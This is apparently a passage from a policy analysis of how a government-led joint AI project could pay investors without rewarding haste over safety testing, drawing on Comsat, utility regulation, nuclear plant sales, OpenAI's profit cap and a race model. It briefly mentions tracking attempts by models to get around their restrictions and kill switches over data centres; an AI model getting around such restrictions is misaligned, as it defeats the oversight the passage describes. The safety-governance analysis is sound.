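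A contract should also cover early losses and set how long the promise lasts. Courts are more likely to enforce a specific contract than investors' expectations. In United States v. Winstar (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government owed damages to savings institutions after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them by contract. Comsat had no contractual promise of a minimum profit.

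An international agreement adds another risk, because its members can renegotiate it. The founders of Intelsat accepted terms that favoured the United States on condition that they would renegotiate them later. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, down from an initial 60.1%, and led to Comsat losing its job as manager by 1979. MacKinnon agreed with Comsat that this had made its business riskier.

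The return held up better than the control. Reber told Safely in 1984 that the 14% target had never changed. By 1999 members were earning 14% to 18%, according to *In the Matter of Direct Access to the INTELSAT System* (1999), the FCC decision that ended Comsat's exclusive right to sell Intelsat's capacity in the United States. Customers who bought directly from Intelsat could save 10% to 71%. The FCC held that ending the exclusive right was not a taking, since Comsat would still earn a return on its investment in Intelsat. Investors in a joint project might therefore keep a promised return on their capital but lose the profitable business they had built around the project.

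### Would investors still be in a hurry?

Investors who receive the same amount every year lose no money if the company spends six more months on testing. They also gain nothing from the testing if the payments would continue after an accident. The table compares several kinds of promise using the testing example, in which the extra testing reduces the chance of a business-ending accident from 3% to 1%. Figures in brackets include business lost to a rival.

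| What investors hold, with effects in billions of invented dollars | Cost of delay | Gain from lower risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | −20 (−50) | +30 | +10 (−20) |
| 10% on $200 billion, whatever happens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% on $200 billion, lost after an accident | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| The same, but starting only when the model is released | −10 | +4 | −6 |
| 10% on $1.5 trillion, lost after an accident | 0 | +30 | +30 |
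| Ordinary shares, with a promise to restore their full value after an accident | −20 (−50) | 0 | −20 (−50) |

A permanent payment of $20 billion a year is worth $200 billion at a 10% cost of capital. If investors would forfeit the payment after an accident, cutting the risk of an accident by two percentage points is worth $4 billion to them. Ordinary shareholders gain more from the same cut, $30 billion, but investors with a guaranteed payment no longer lose anything by waiting, so they favour testing even if a rival goes ahead.

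Investors would want a higher rate to compensate for the risk of forfeiture. If they expected a 1% chance of an accident each year, they would ask for 11% instead of 10%, or another $2 billion a year. The project would in effect be buying insurance against carelessness, much as issuers of catastrophe bonds pay high interest to investors who lose their money if, for example, a hurricane strikes. An AI company's owners have more influence over the risk of an accident than bondholders have over a hurricane, so the threat of loss might lead them to push for more safety.

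The arrangement in the last row of the table is the most dangerous. Shareholders would keep the profits from an early release, while the government would cover their losses from an accident, so they would oppose the testing even if the company had no competitor. A guarantee can reduce the pressure to hurry only if it replaces investors' claim on commercial profits.

Investors also have to believe that they could lose the return. The FCC refused to let Comsat earn a return on $25 million that it kept in reserve for a failed launch or similar disaster. The court agreed, and suggested that Comsat could have asked Congress for money after a severe failure. That may have been sensible for satellites, but if an AI contractor's investors expected Congress to rescue them after an accident, they would have little reason to fear one. And if money kept in reserve earned nothing, the company would have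 a reason to keep as little as possible.

### When does the return start?

Utility regulators often leave unfinished facilities out of the rate base because customers aren't using them yet. If a joint project treated an unreleased model the same way, six more months of testing would delay $10 billion of payments. Investors would oppose the testing, even though they would lose their return after an accident.

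The project could start the payments before release, or add interest for the waiting period. The FCC chose to pay Comsat interest on satellites under construction at the prime rate, the rate banks charge their most reliable customers. It assumed this would always be higher than what Comsat would pay on its own bonds. But by the time of the appeal the prime rate was 7.25%, while the FCC put Comsat's cost of debt at 10.2%, so the court told the FCC to reconsider.

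A mistake of this size would weaken an AI company's safety incentive but might not reverse it. If investors needed 10% a year and received 7.25% during the extra six months, the delay would cost them $2.75 billion on a $200 billion base. The lower risk of forfeiture would be worth $4 billion to them, so they would still gain $1.25 billion overall.

The rate base also affects what a company does with a model that fails its tests. Suppose a model cost $20 billion to train. If only released models count towards the base, investors lose the whole $20 billion when the company scraps it, so the company has a strong reason to keep looking for a way to release it. The FCC let Comsat include failed satellites and launches in its base. A joint project could do the same for models that a company abandons because they are unsafe, while excluding any that cause an accident after release. It would have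 to check that companies weren't starting hopeless training runs just to earn a return on them.

Bonuses for saving money could weaken investors' incentive to support safety testing. The FCC offered Comsat up to one extra percentage point of return for cutting costs. A similar bonus on a $200 billion base would be worth up to $2 billion a year. If six more months of testing cost the company one year's bonus, investors with a forfeitable return would still gain $2 billion from the testing, but investors with an unconditional return would lose $2 billion and oppose it. The bonus should therefore reward savings on things like electricity and construction, but not on testing.

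### Would a company buy too many data centres?

In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a regulated company may invest too much in capital when the regulator allows a return above the company's cost of capital. If investors need 8% and the regulator allows 10%, every extra dollar of plant earns them two cents a year more than they need, so the company has a reason to buy a machine even where hiring people would be cheaper.

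In their model, a profit-maximizing company treats capital as if it cost

*r* − *λ*(*s* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *λ*)

where *r* is its real cost of capital, *s* is the allowed return, and *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the extra profit it would make if the regulator let it earn one more dollar. With *r* at 8%, *s* at 10% and *λ* at 0.5, the company invests as if capital cost only 6%. If the allowed return equalled the cost of capital, this bias would disappear, but regulators can only estimate what investors need.

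Economists have disagreed about how much this matters. Léon Courville's 1974 study of American power plants found that they used too much capital, but William Boyes's 1976 study didn't find the effect. Regulators can also refuse to count plant that a company didn't need. The FCC, for instance, left spare cash out of Comsat's rate base. Reber estimated that Comsat could have built the international system with $60 million less than it raised.

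The effect would be a safety problem in AI because making a model more powerful mainly takes more computing. With the same two-point margin, an extra $100 billion of data centres would earn investors $2 billion a year above the return they needed. The company would have a reason to recommend larger training runs even if the project's safety experts weren't ready for them, and officials would find it hard to tell whether the company needed the chips.

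The same bias could encourage safety measures that require a lot of equipment. A company would willingly build a secure data centre or a separate cluster of chips for testing, since both would enter the rate base. Pollution control provides some evidence for this. Meredith Fowlie found in a 2010 study that when American coal plants had to reduce their nitrogen oxide emissions, those with regulated returns were more likely to choose expensive equipment than those selling electricity in competitive markets.

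But much safety work depends on people. If a company spends $10 billion on a testing cluster, a two-point margin earns its investors an extra $200 million a year. If it spends $1 billion on researchers to look for dangerous behaviour, the project reimburses their salaries and the investors earn nothing extra. The company might buy the cluster and understaff it.

British energy regulation offers a partial solution. Since 2013 the regulator, Ofgem, has put a set share of a network company's total spending into its rate base, whether the money goes on equipment or wages. If a joint project added 50% of all testing costs to the base, the company would earn a return on half its spending on researchers as well as half its spending on chips. It might then hire more testers than it needed, but that would be less worrying than building too many data centres.

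### What happened when nuclear plants lost their regulated returns?

The US nuclear industry offers a test of whether regulated returns make operators safer. For decades, most American reactors belonged to utilities with regulated returns. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase their profits.

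*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Catherine Hausman, 2014) compares how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold with how it changed over the same period at the reactors they kept. This difference-in-differences design removes the influence of anything that affected all reactors equally, such as a new national safety rule. The safety measures include fires, workers' radiation exposure, serious enforcement actions by the federal regulator, and events that could lead to an accident, such as unplanned shutdowns.

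Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in a 2012 study that the sales and the mergers that came with them were associated with a 10% increase in output, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. More hours of operation give more chances for something to go wrong, so even an unchanged number of incidents would mean slightly fewer per hour.

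The likely explanation is that safer plants were often more profitable. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts, so an owner selling at market prices has a strong reason to maintain it well. A regulated utility could often pass much of the cost of an outage on to its customers. An operator with a steady return may have no reason to cut corners, but it may also have little reason to fix a pump before it breaks.

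Hausman's results don't fully rule out other explanations. Many of the buyers already ran several reactors and may have been better operators than a local utility with only one. Her measures also mostly count minor incidents. No American reactor melted down after the sales, but meltdowns are so rare that this is weak evidence about whether the sales changed the risk.

The regulated utilities could also lose their returns. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the state's regulator removed it from the owners' rate base, so customers stopped paying a return on it. The owners' parent company stopped paying dividends the following year. Utilities elsewhere knew they could lose a great deal in an accident, yet the reactors they later sold did no worse under owners without regulated returns. This counts against assuming that a guaranteed return would make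 an AI company safer, even if investors could forfeit it.

### Does the nuclear evidence apply to AI?

Nuclear owners can't usually make more money by starting a reactor before it is ready, because a fault is likely to shut it down, but an AI company can release a model with a hidden flaw and sell it for months before anyone notices. The reactors in Hausman's study were also already running, so their owners weren't racing to launch a new product, and they didn't permanently lose customers to a competitor by spending a few more days on maintenance. In the testing example, shareholders oppose the delay because of the rival. A guaranteed return might therefore do more good in AI than in nuclear power, since it would remove a competitive pressure that reactor owners hardly faced.

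Reactor owners also work under unusually close supervision. Federal inspectors have offices at every plant, and the government can order a reactor to shut down. American owners share some of the cost of a serious accident at any reactor, so they have a reason to watch one another. These arrangements stayed in place when the reactors changed hands, and may explain why a large change in how owners made money did so little harm. A joint project that replaced commercial profits with a guaranteed return, but had weaker inspection, might not do as well.

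The inspectors also know what to count. Unplanned shutdowns and high radiation doses are easy to record, and regulators have decades of experience in judging how serious they are. A joint project could keep similar records of security breaches, failed tests and attempts by a model to get around its restrictions. But a low count could mean either that the models were safe or that nobody had looked hard enough for problems, and a company whose return depended on the count would have an incentive not to look.

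## What would a share of revenue or profit do to safety incentives?

A guaranteed return pays investors the same amount however well a project does. A government could instead pay them a percentage of what the project earns. This would cost the government little in a bad year and, if AI became as valuable as investors hope, could pay them far more than a contractor's fee. But it would give them a financial interest in when the project released its models.

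### Four ways to share the earnings

With a revenue share, investors receive a fixed percentage of sales before the project pays its costs. With a profit share, they receive a percentage of what is left after costs. A capped profit share stops once the payments reach an agreed total. Investors could also own shares in the joint project, which they might be able to sell and which would give them part of its profit for as long as it lasted.

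The company in the testing example has $80 billion of revenue and $40 billion of profit a year, so 10% of its revenue and 20% of its profit both come to $8 billion. The two shares would pay very different amounts at a loss-making company with large revenue. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani*. A 10% revenue share would have paid investors about $1 billion for that quarter, while a profit share would have paid nothing.

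A profit share also needs a definition of profit. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million in the first half of 2026, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that its loss before tax was about $80.7 billion. Most of the difference came from accounting charges on convertible notes and similar instruments, which grew because the company had become more valuable. Investors with a share of pre-tax profit could therefore receive nothing in a year when the business did very well.

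### Shares in the joint project

In MacAskill's plan, the United States would own 52% of the project, the other founding members would together own 15%, and non-member countries that had agreed to stop training frontier models would own 10%. Later members, including companies and individuals, could buy the remaining 23% in stages. In Forethought's note, companies and individuals get a share of the profits but no votes.

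To compensate the owners of today's AI companies, the project would have to give them these shares or sell them at a discount. The profit it would then need is

yearly project profit = investors' required return ÷ their share of the project

Investors in Anthropic need about $150 billion a year on a $1.5 trillion valuation, and investors in Anthropic and OpenAI together need $275 billion.

| Share given to existing investors | Profit needed for Anthropic's investors | Profit needed for both companies' investors |
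|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 trillion | $5.5 trillion |
| 10% | $1.5 trillion | $2.75 trillion |
| 23% | $650 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 50% | $300 billion | $550 billion |

Even if the project gave away the whole 23%, it would have to earn $1.2 trillion a year, more than four times the operating profit that Damodaran forecast for Anthropic in 2036. If investors expected the profit to grow by 5% a year, about $600 billion would be enough in the first year. A project with the only AGI in the world might earn $1.2 trillion a year, since that is only about 1% of world output. But investors who expected such profits would also put a higher value on the companies they were giving up.

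Selling shares to existing investors at a discount would also be expensive for the governments. MacAskill wants to sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs, and he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project were worth $5 trillion and sold these shares at half price, existing investors would gain $575 billion, about a fifth of what the two companies are worth, and the governments would have to find that amount elsewhere.

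### Six more months of testing on a revenue share

Suppose investors in the testing example receive 10% of revenue, or $8 billion a year, for the next five years. That share is worth about $30 billion at a 10% discount rate. Six more months of testing would cost them $4 billion. It would also cut the chance of a business-ending accident by two percentage points, but that is worth only $0.6 billion to them, so they would oppose the testing even if the company had no rival.

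A permanent share can reverse this result. The company is worth 37.5 times its yearly profit because investors expect the profit to grow. If they value the revenue share at the same multiple, the share is worth $300 billion. The delay still costs $4 billion, but the testing now protects $6 billion.

| 10% revenue share, in billions of invented dollars | Value | Cost of delay | Gain from lower risk | Total |
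|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, with a fixed end date | 30 | −4 | +0.6 | −3.4 |
| Five years, extended by the length of any delay | 30 | −1.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Permanent, with no growth | 80 | −4 | +1.6 | −2.4 |
| Permanent, with the growth shareholders expect | 300 | −4 | +6 | +2 |

The third row shows that a permanent share doesn't always lead recipients to favour testing. The delay costs them half a year's payments and removes a 2% risk of losing everything, so they favour testing only if their share is worth more than 25 years' payments (0.5 ÷ 0.02). Somebody with 1% of revenue would want the same decision as somebody with 10%, but would have a tenth as much at stake.

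If investors receive a share of revenue or profit for only a short term, they have a reason to favor haste. They lose income when safety testing delays a release, and they have little claim on the later income that the testing protects. If a government can promise payments for only ten years, it should at least extend the term when the project delays a release, and add interest for the wait.

A rival would give even the owners of the fast-growing permanent share a financial reason to oppose testing. In the example, shareholders lose another $30 billion to the rival, or 2% of the company's value. If a $300 billion revenue share fell by the same percentage, its owners would lose $6 billion. That would outweigh the $2 billion they would otherwise gain from testing and leave them $4 billion worse off.

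### Who pays for safety work?

Suppose the company spends an extra $5 billion a year on safety researchers, and its sales don't change. Investors with 10% of revenue lose nothing, but investors with 20% of profit lose $1 billion a year. Similarly, if the company in the testing example had to keep paying for all its chips and staff during the delay, six months of testing would cost the profit-share investors $8 billion instead of $4 billion, while the revenue-share investors would still lose $4 billion.

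A revenue share weakens the company's own incentive to buy safeguards more than a profit share does. Under a 10% revenue share, the company keeps 90 cents of each extra dollar of sales but pays all of the extra cost. It would turn down a safeguard that cost $95 million and brought in $100 million from cautious customers, because it would keep only $90 million of those sales. Under a 20% profit share, it would still buy the safeguard, because it would keep 80% of the $5 million profit. A profit share is therefore better if the company decides on safety spending alone, but a revenue share is better if the recipients have influence over that spending, because they pay none of the cost.

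A contract could exclude safety costs from the profit calculation so that investors had no reason to complain about them. The company would then have to show which costs were for safety, which could be difficult because the same chips can be used to test one model and train the next.

### What does a cap change?

A cap matters most when a risky plan has a small chance of an enormous profit. Suppose a careful plan is certain to be worth $1.5 trillion to investors. A rushed plan has a 20% chance of being worth $10 trillion and an 80% chance of causing an accident that leaves them with nothing. On average the rushed plan is worth $2 trillion, so investors who care only about the average choose it. If a cap limits them to $3 trillion, the rushed plan is worth only $600 billion to them, and they prefer the careful one. They would switch to the careful plan under any cap below $7.5 trillion, but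 not under a higher one.

OpenAI set a very high cap on its investors' returns. When it created a profit-making company in 2019, it limited its first investors to 100 times what they had put in and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent (OpenAI, 2019). It negotiated the multiple with each investor and expected to offer lower ones in later rounds. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would rise to more than 600 times in ten years.

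OpenAI grew so quickly that even this limit came within reach. A commenter on *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* calculated that if the company had been worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its first investors would have reached the cap when it was worth $300 billion. The commenter did not account for later share issues, which reduced each early investor's percentage stake.

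OpenAI removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring, partly to make raising money easier. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that the new company can pay investors unlimited returns, and that the nonprofit received a 26% stake. Sam Altman told Fortune (2025) that better access to capital would help the company make acquisitions. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because of the company's unusual governance, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*.

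Altman gave another reason in a letter that OpenAI published in May 2025. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it seemed that one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. A joint project with a ban on outside training would be such a dominant effort, so his reasoning supports a cap for the project. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the restructuring, quotes him as saying in 2020 that the possibility of capturing most future wealth was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

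There is little sign that the cap made OpenAI more cautious. The company released ChatGPT and GPT-4 while the cap was in force, and competed as hard as any other company. But a limit of 100 times would rarely have affected a decision about a single release, so OpenAI's record is weak evidence of what a limit of two or three times would do.

### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue

Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue from product sales, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). The payments run through 2030, and an amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced in April caps their total. The companies didn't publish the amount, but Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks* cites a report by The Information that it is $38 billion. Exame's *OpenAI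 renegocia acordo com Microsoft e deve economizar US$ 97 bilhões* (2026) reports that OpenAI might have paid as much as $135 billion by 2030 without the cap.

A short-term revenue share normally gives its holder a reason to rush, but this cap may remove most of that incentive. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, OpenAI's sales were running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, so Microsoft's share was about $10 billion a year. Without a cap, losing six months of sales would cost Microsoft $5 billion. If OpenAI grows enough to reach the cap well before 2030, Microsoft will still collect the same total, only later. At a 10% discount rate, receiving the whole $38 billion six months late would cost it less than $2 billion.

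The amendment also removed a clause that could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI. The revenue payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in Microsoft's words. This rule is sensible for a joint project to copy, because investors who would lose their payments when an expert panel declared that a model had reached AGI would have a reason to dispute the finding, and perhaps to discourage the tests behind it.

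Microsoft has other interests in OpenAI that may matter more. In April its shares in the company were worth $135 billion, more than three times the reported cap. It also sells computing power to OpenAI. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. For the revenue share to account for all of this, OpenAI would have had to sell $120 billion of products, far more than it did. Most of the money must therefore have come from other business, mainly computing. As a supplier of computing power, Microsoft gains from larger training runs whether or not it has a share of OpenAI's sales.

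### The windfall clause

A cap can also be gradual. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The percentage rises with the company's profit, as in an income tax, but the bands depend on the size of the world economy.

| Company's profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that it gives away |
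|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company that earns a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company keeps the first $268 billion, then gives away 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. It gives away a total of $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profit. The paper estimates that making this promise in 2019 would have an expected cost to a company of less than $1 billion, because the company would have only a 1% chance of ever earning so much.

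The clause would hardly affect today's companies. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company that earned $275 billion would give away less than $2 billion. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way between taxes and voluntary giving. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall, but argue that companies can sign a promise without waiting for a political majority, and that the money could go to people in any country. They also worry that companies would use accounting tricks to avoid paying, and Anthropic's two very different losses for the same six months suggest that this worry is justified.

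The clause is a weaker safety measure than a hard cap because its designers wanted companies always to gain from earning more. Investors would keep at least half of every extra dollar, so the prospect of enormous profits would still attract them. A joint project could use the same kind of schedule with steeper rates. It might pay investors 20% of its profit up to $500 billion a year, 5% of the next $500 billion and nothing above that. Investors would then receive at most $125 billion a year and would gain nothing from pushing annual profit above $1 trillion.

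### Would sharing profits slow a race?

So far each investor has owned a claim on one developer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a model that helps show what would happen if developers also shared in one another's success.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is called enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, it values a rival's success as much as its own.

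Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε* ÷ *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε* ÷ *n* on average. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal:

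*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Lower enmity makes every team more careful, and profit sharing can lower it. If the winner keeps 60% of the profit and each of two rivals gets 20%, a rival's success is worth a third as much to a team as its own, so enmity (*e*) is two thirds. The table applies the formula to three teams with *μ* set at 1.

| How the teams split the winner's profit | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
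|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps everything | 1 | 67% |
| 60% to the winner, 20% to each rival | 0.67 | 50% |
| 50% to the winner, 25% to each rival | 0.5 | 33% |
| 40% to the winner, 30% to each rival | 0.25 | 0% |

The percentages depend on invented values, so only the direction of the result matters. The teams have to share a lot, though not necessarily equally, to stop cutting safety.

More information makes the race more dangerous in this model. If every team knows how capable the others are, the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 75% when the winner keeps everything, and from 33% to 53% when it keeps half. A leader that knows it has a close rival has a reason to take risks. Profit sharing still lowers the chance of disaster, but by 22 percentage points instead of 34.

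The model assumes that safety always slows a team down, that only one team can win, and that all the teams feel the same enmity. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader suggests that a system may need to be fairly safe to work at all, so teams would have a reason to be careful even in a race. The same reader proposes adding a government regulator to the model. The model also treats a team as one person who receives the profit and chooses the level of safety, while in a company the investors would receive the shared profit and the managers would choose how safe to be.

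Google already owns 13.7% of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI. Playtech reports that both agreed to buy non-voting Anthropic shares as part of a $26 billion deal with seven technology companies. These companies still compete hard, as the model predicts for stakes this small. If Google received 13.7% of the value of Anthropic's success, its enmity would fall only from 1 to about 0.86. Larger stakes could raise objections under competition law, since companies that share profits also have less reason to cut prices.

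Shares in a joint project would go much further. If investors in Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all owned the same project shares, none of them would care which company's researchers made the breakthrough. But a rival in a country that hadn't joined would still have its own prize.

### The government's cut of Nvidia's sales to China

Governments can have a financial interest in haste too. The United States, for example, has recently tried taking a share of the revenue from sales that it also has to license for national security reasons.

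In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier export limits. Three months later it told the company sales could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Reporter.gr's *Η Nvidia χάνει έδαφος στην Κίνα* reports that in December President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200 on condition that the government received 25% of the sales.

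The legal basis for the 15% payment was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids charging a fee for an export licence. Nvidia said later in August that the government hadn't published a rule requiring the payment. The 25% cut was instead a tariff on imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* explains that the chips must be tested in the United States before they go to China, and that the government charges the tariff when they enter the United States. A tariff on imports isn't formally a tax on exports, though here it has much the same effect.

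The government could have collected about $13.5 billion from its 25% share, because Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each (Investor.bg, *САЩ одобриха износа вторите по мощност AI чипове на Nvidia за Китай*). But China restricted imports of the chips, and in July a US official told Congress that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips, which would have brought the government at most $600 million. Nvidia had stopped shipping them by mid-November.

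The public evidence can't show whether Trump would have approved the chip sales without a payment. Saif Khan, who worked on technology at the White House under President Biden, warned that the new rule would greatly increase China's AI capabilities. The White House replied that selling American chips would discourage Chinese companies such as Huawei from catching up. The timing gives this explanation some support, since the government agreed to resume H20 sales a month before it arranged to take a share. The government also limited its own income by capping H200 exports at half of what Nvidia sold to American customers. But Trump announced the H200 decision and the 25% payment together, as an exchange.

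A few hundred million dollars is a tiny part of a $7 trillion federal budget, so the government could stop these exports with little effect on its finances. Income from a joint project could be harder to give up. If the project earned $1.2 trillion a year, the amount needed for a 23% stake to compensate existing investors, the US government's 52% stake would bring in $624 billion a year, or about 9% of federal spending.

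### Who could stop a release?

In MacAskill's plan, the countries that vote on releases also receive the profits, and the country with the most votes receives the most money. The United States could block any release, since no two-thirds majority is possible without its 52%. Other countries would find it harder to block a release that the United States wanted. Companies' shares carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only the remaining votes, the United States would have 67.5% of them, slightly more than two thirds. MacAskill's note also requires agreement from two thirds of the nine founding members, so any four of them could stop a release. His draft treaty includes only the two-thirds vote, though, and the final version should restore the second condition.

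The other founders would often have more reason than the United States to be careful. Suppose the joint project faces the decision in the testing example, with a rival abroad. The delay costs its owners $20 billion, and the United States bears 52% of that, or $10.4 billion. Outsiders gain $100 billion from the lower risk. The United States would benefit from testing only if Americans received more than about a tenth of that gain. The other eight founders would lose $3 billion between them, so they would favour testing if their citizens received more than 3% of the gain. They have about 5% of the world's population, so their citizens would receive enough if the gain were spread evenly across the world.

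As a stronger safeguard, the plan would also give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the project's data centres. MacAskill proposes these to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would also let a single worried government shut down a model running there. A government might hesitate to do something so drastic for the sake of six months of testing, especially if it was relying on its share of the profits.

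Private investors with non-voting shares couldn't approve or block a release, but they could still affect the decision. If a contractor's owners held shares in the project, the people who tested the models would work for somebody who profited when a model passed. To avoid this, the project could pay its contractor only a fee and give the shares to investors who had no part in the work. It would also have to forbid bonuses that linked the testers' pay to the value of those shares.

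Governments need a similar separation. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes holding public stakes in existing companies through a separate fund with limited or no voting rights. In a joint project, finance ministries could receive the profits while a separate body decided on releases.

Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with its mission. A joint project could apply this rule to a release board and pay the members the same salary whether they approved a model or sent it back for another six months of testing. Somebody would have to check the members' independence regularly. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* argues that four of the eight directors of the restructured company plausibly don't qualify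 as independent, although the company decided that they do.
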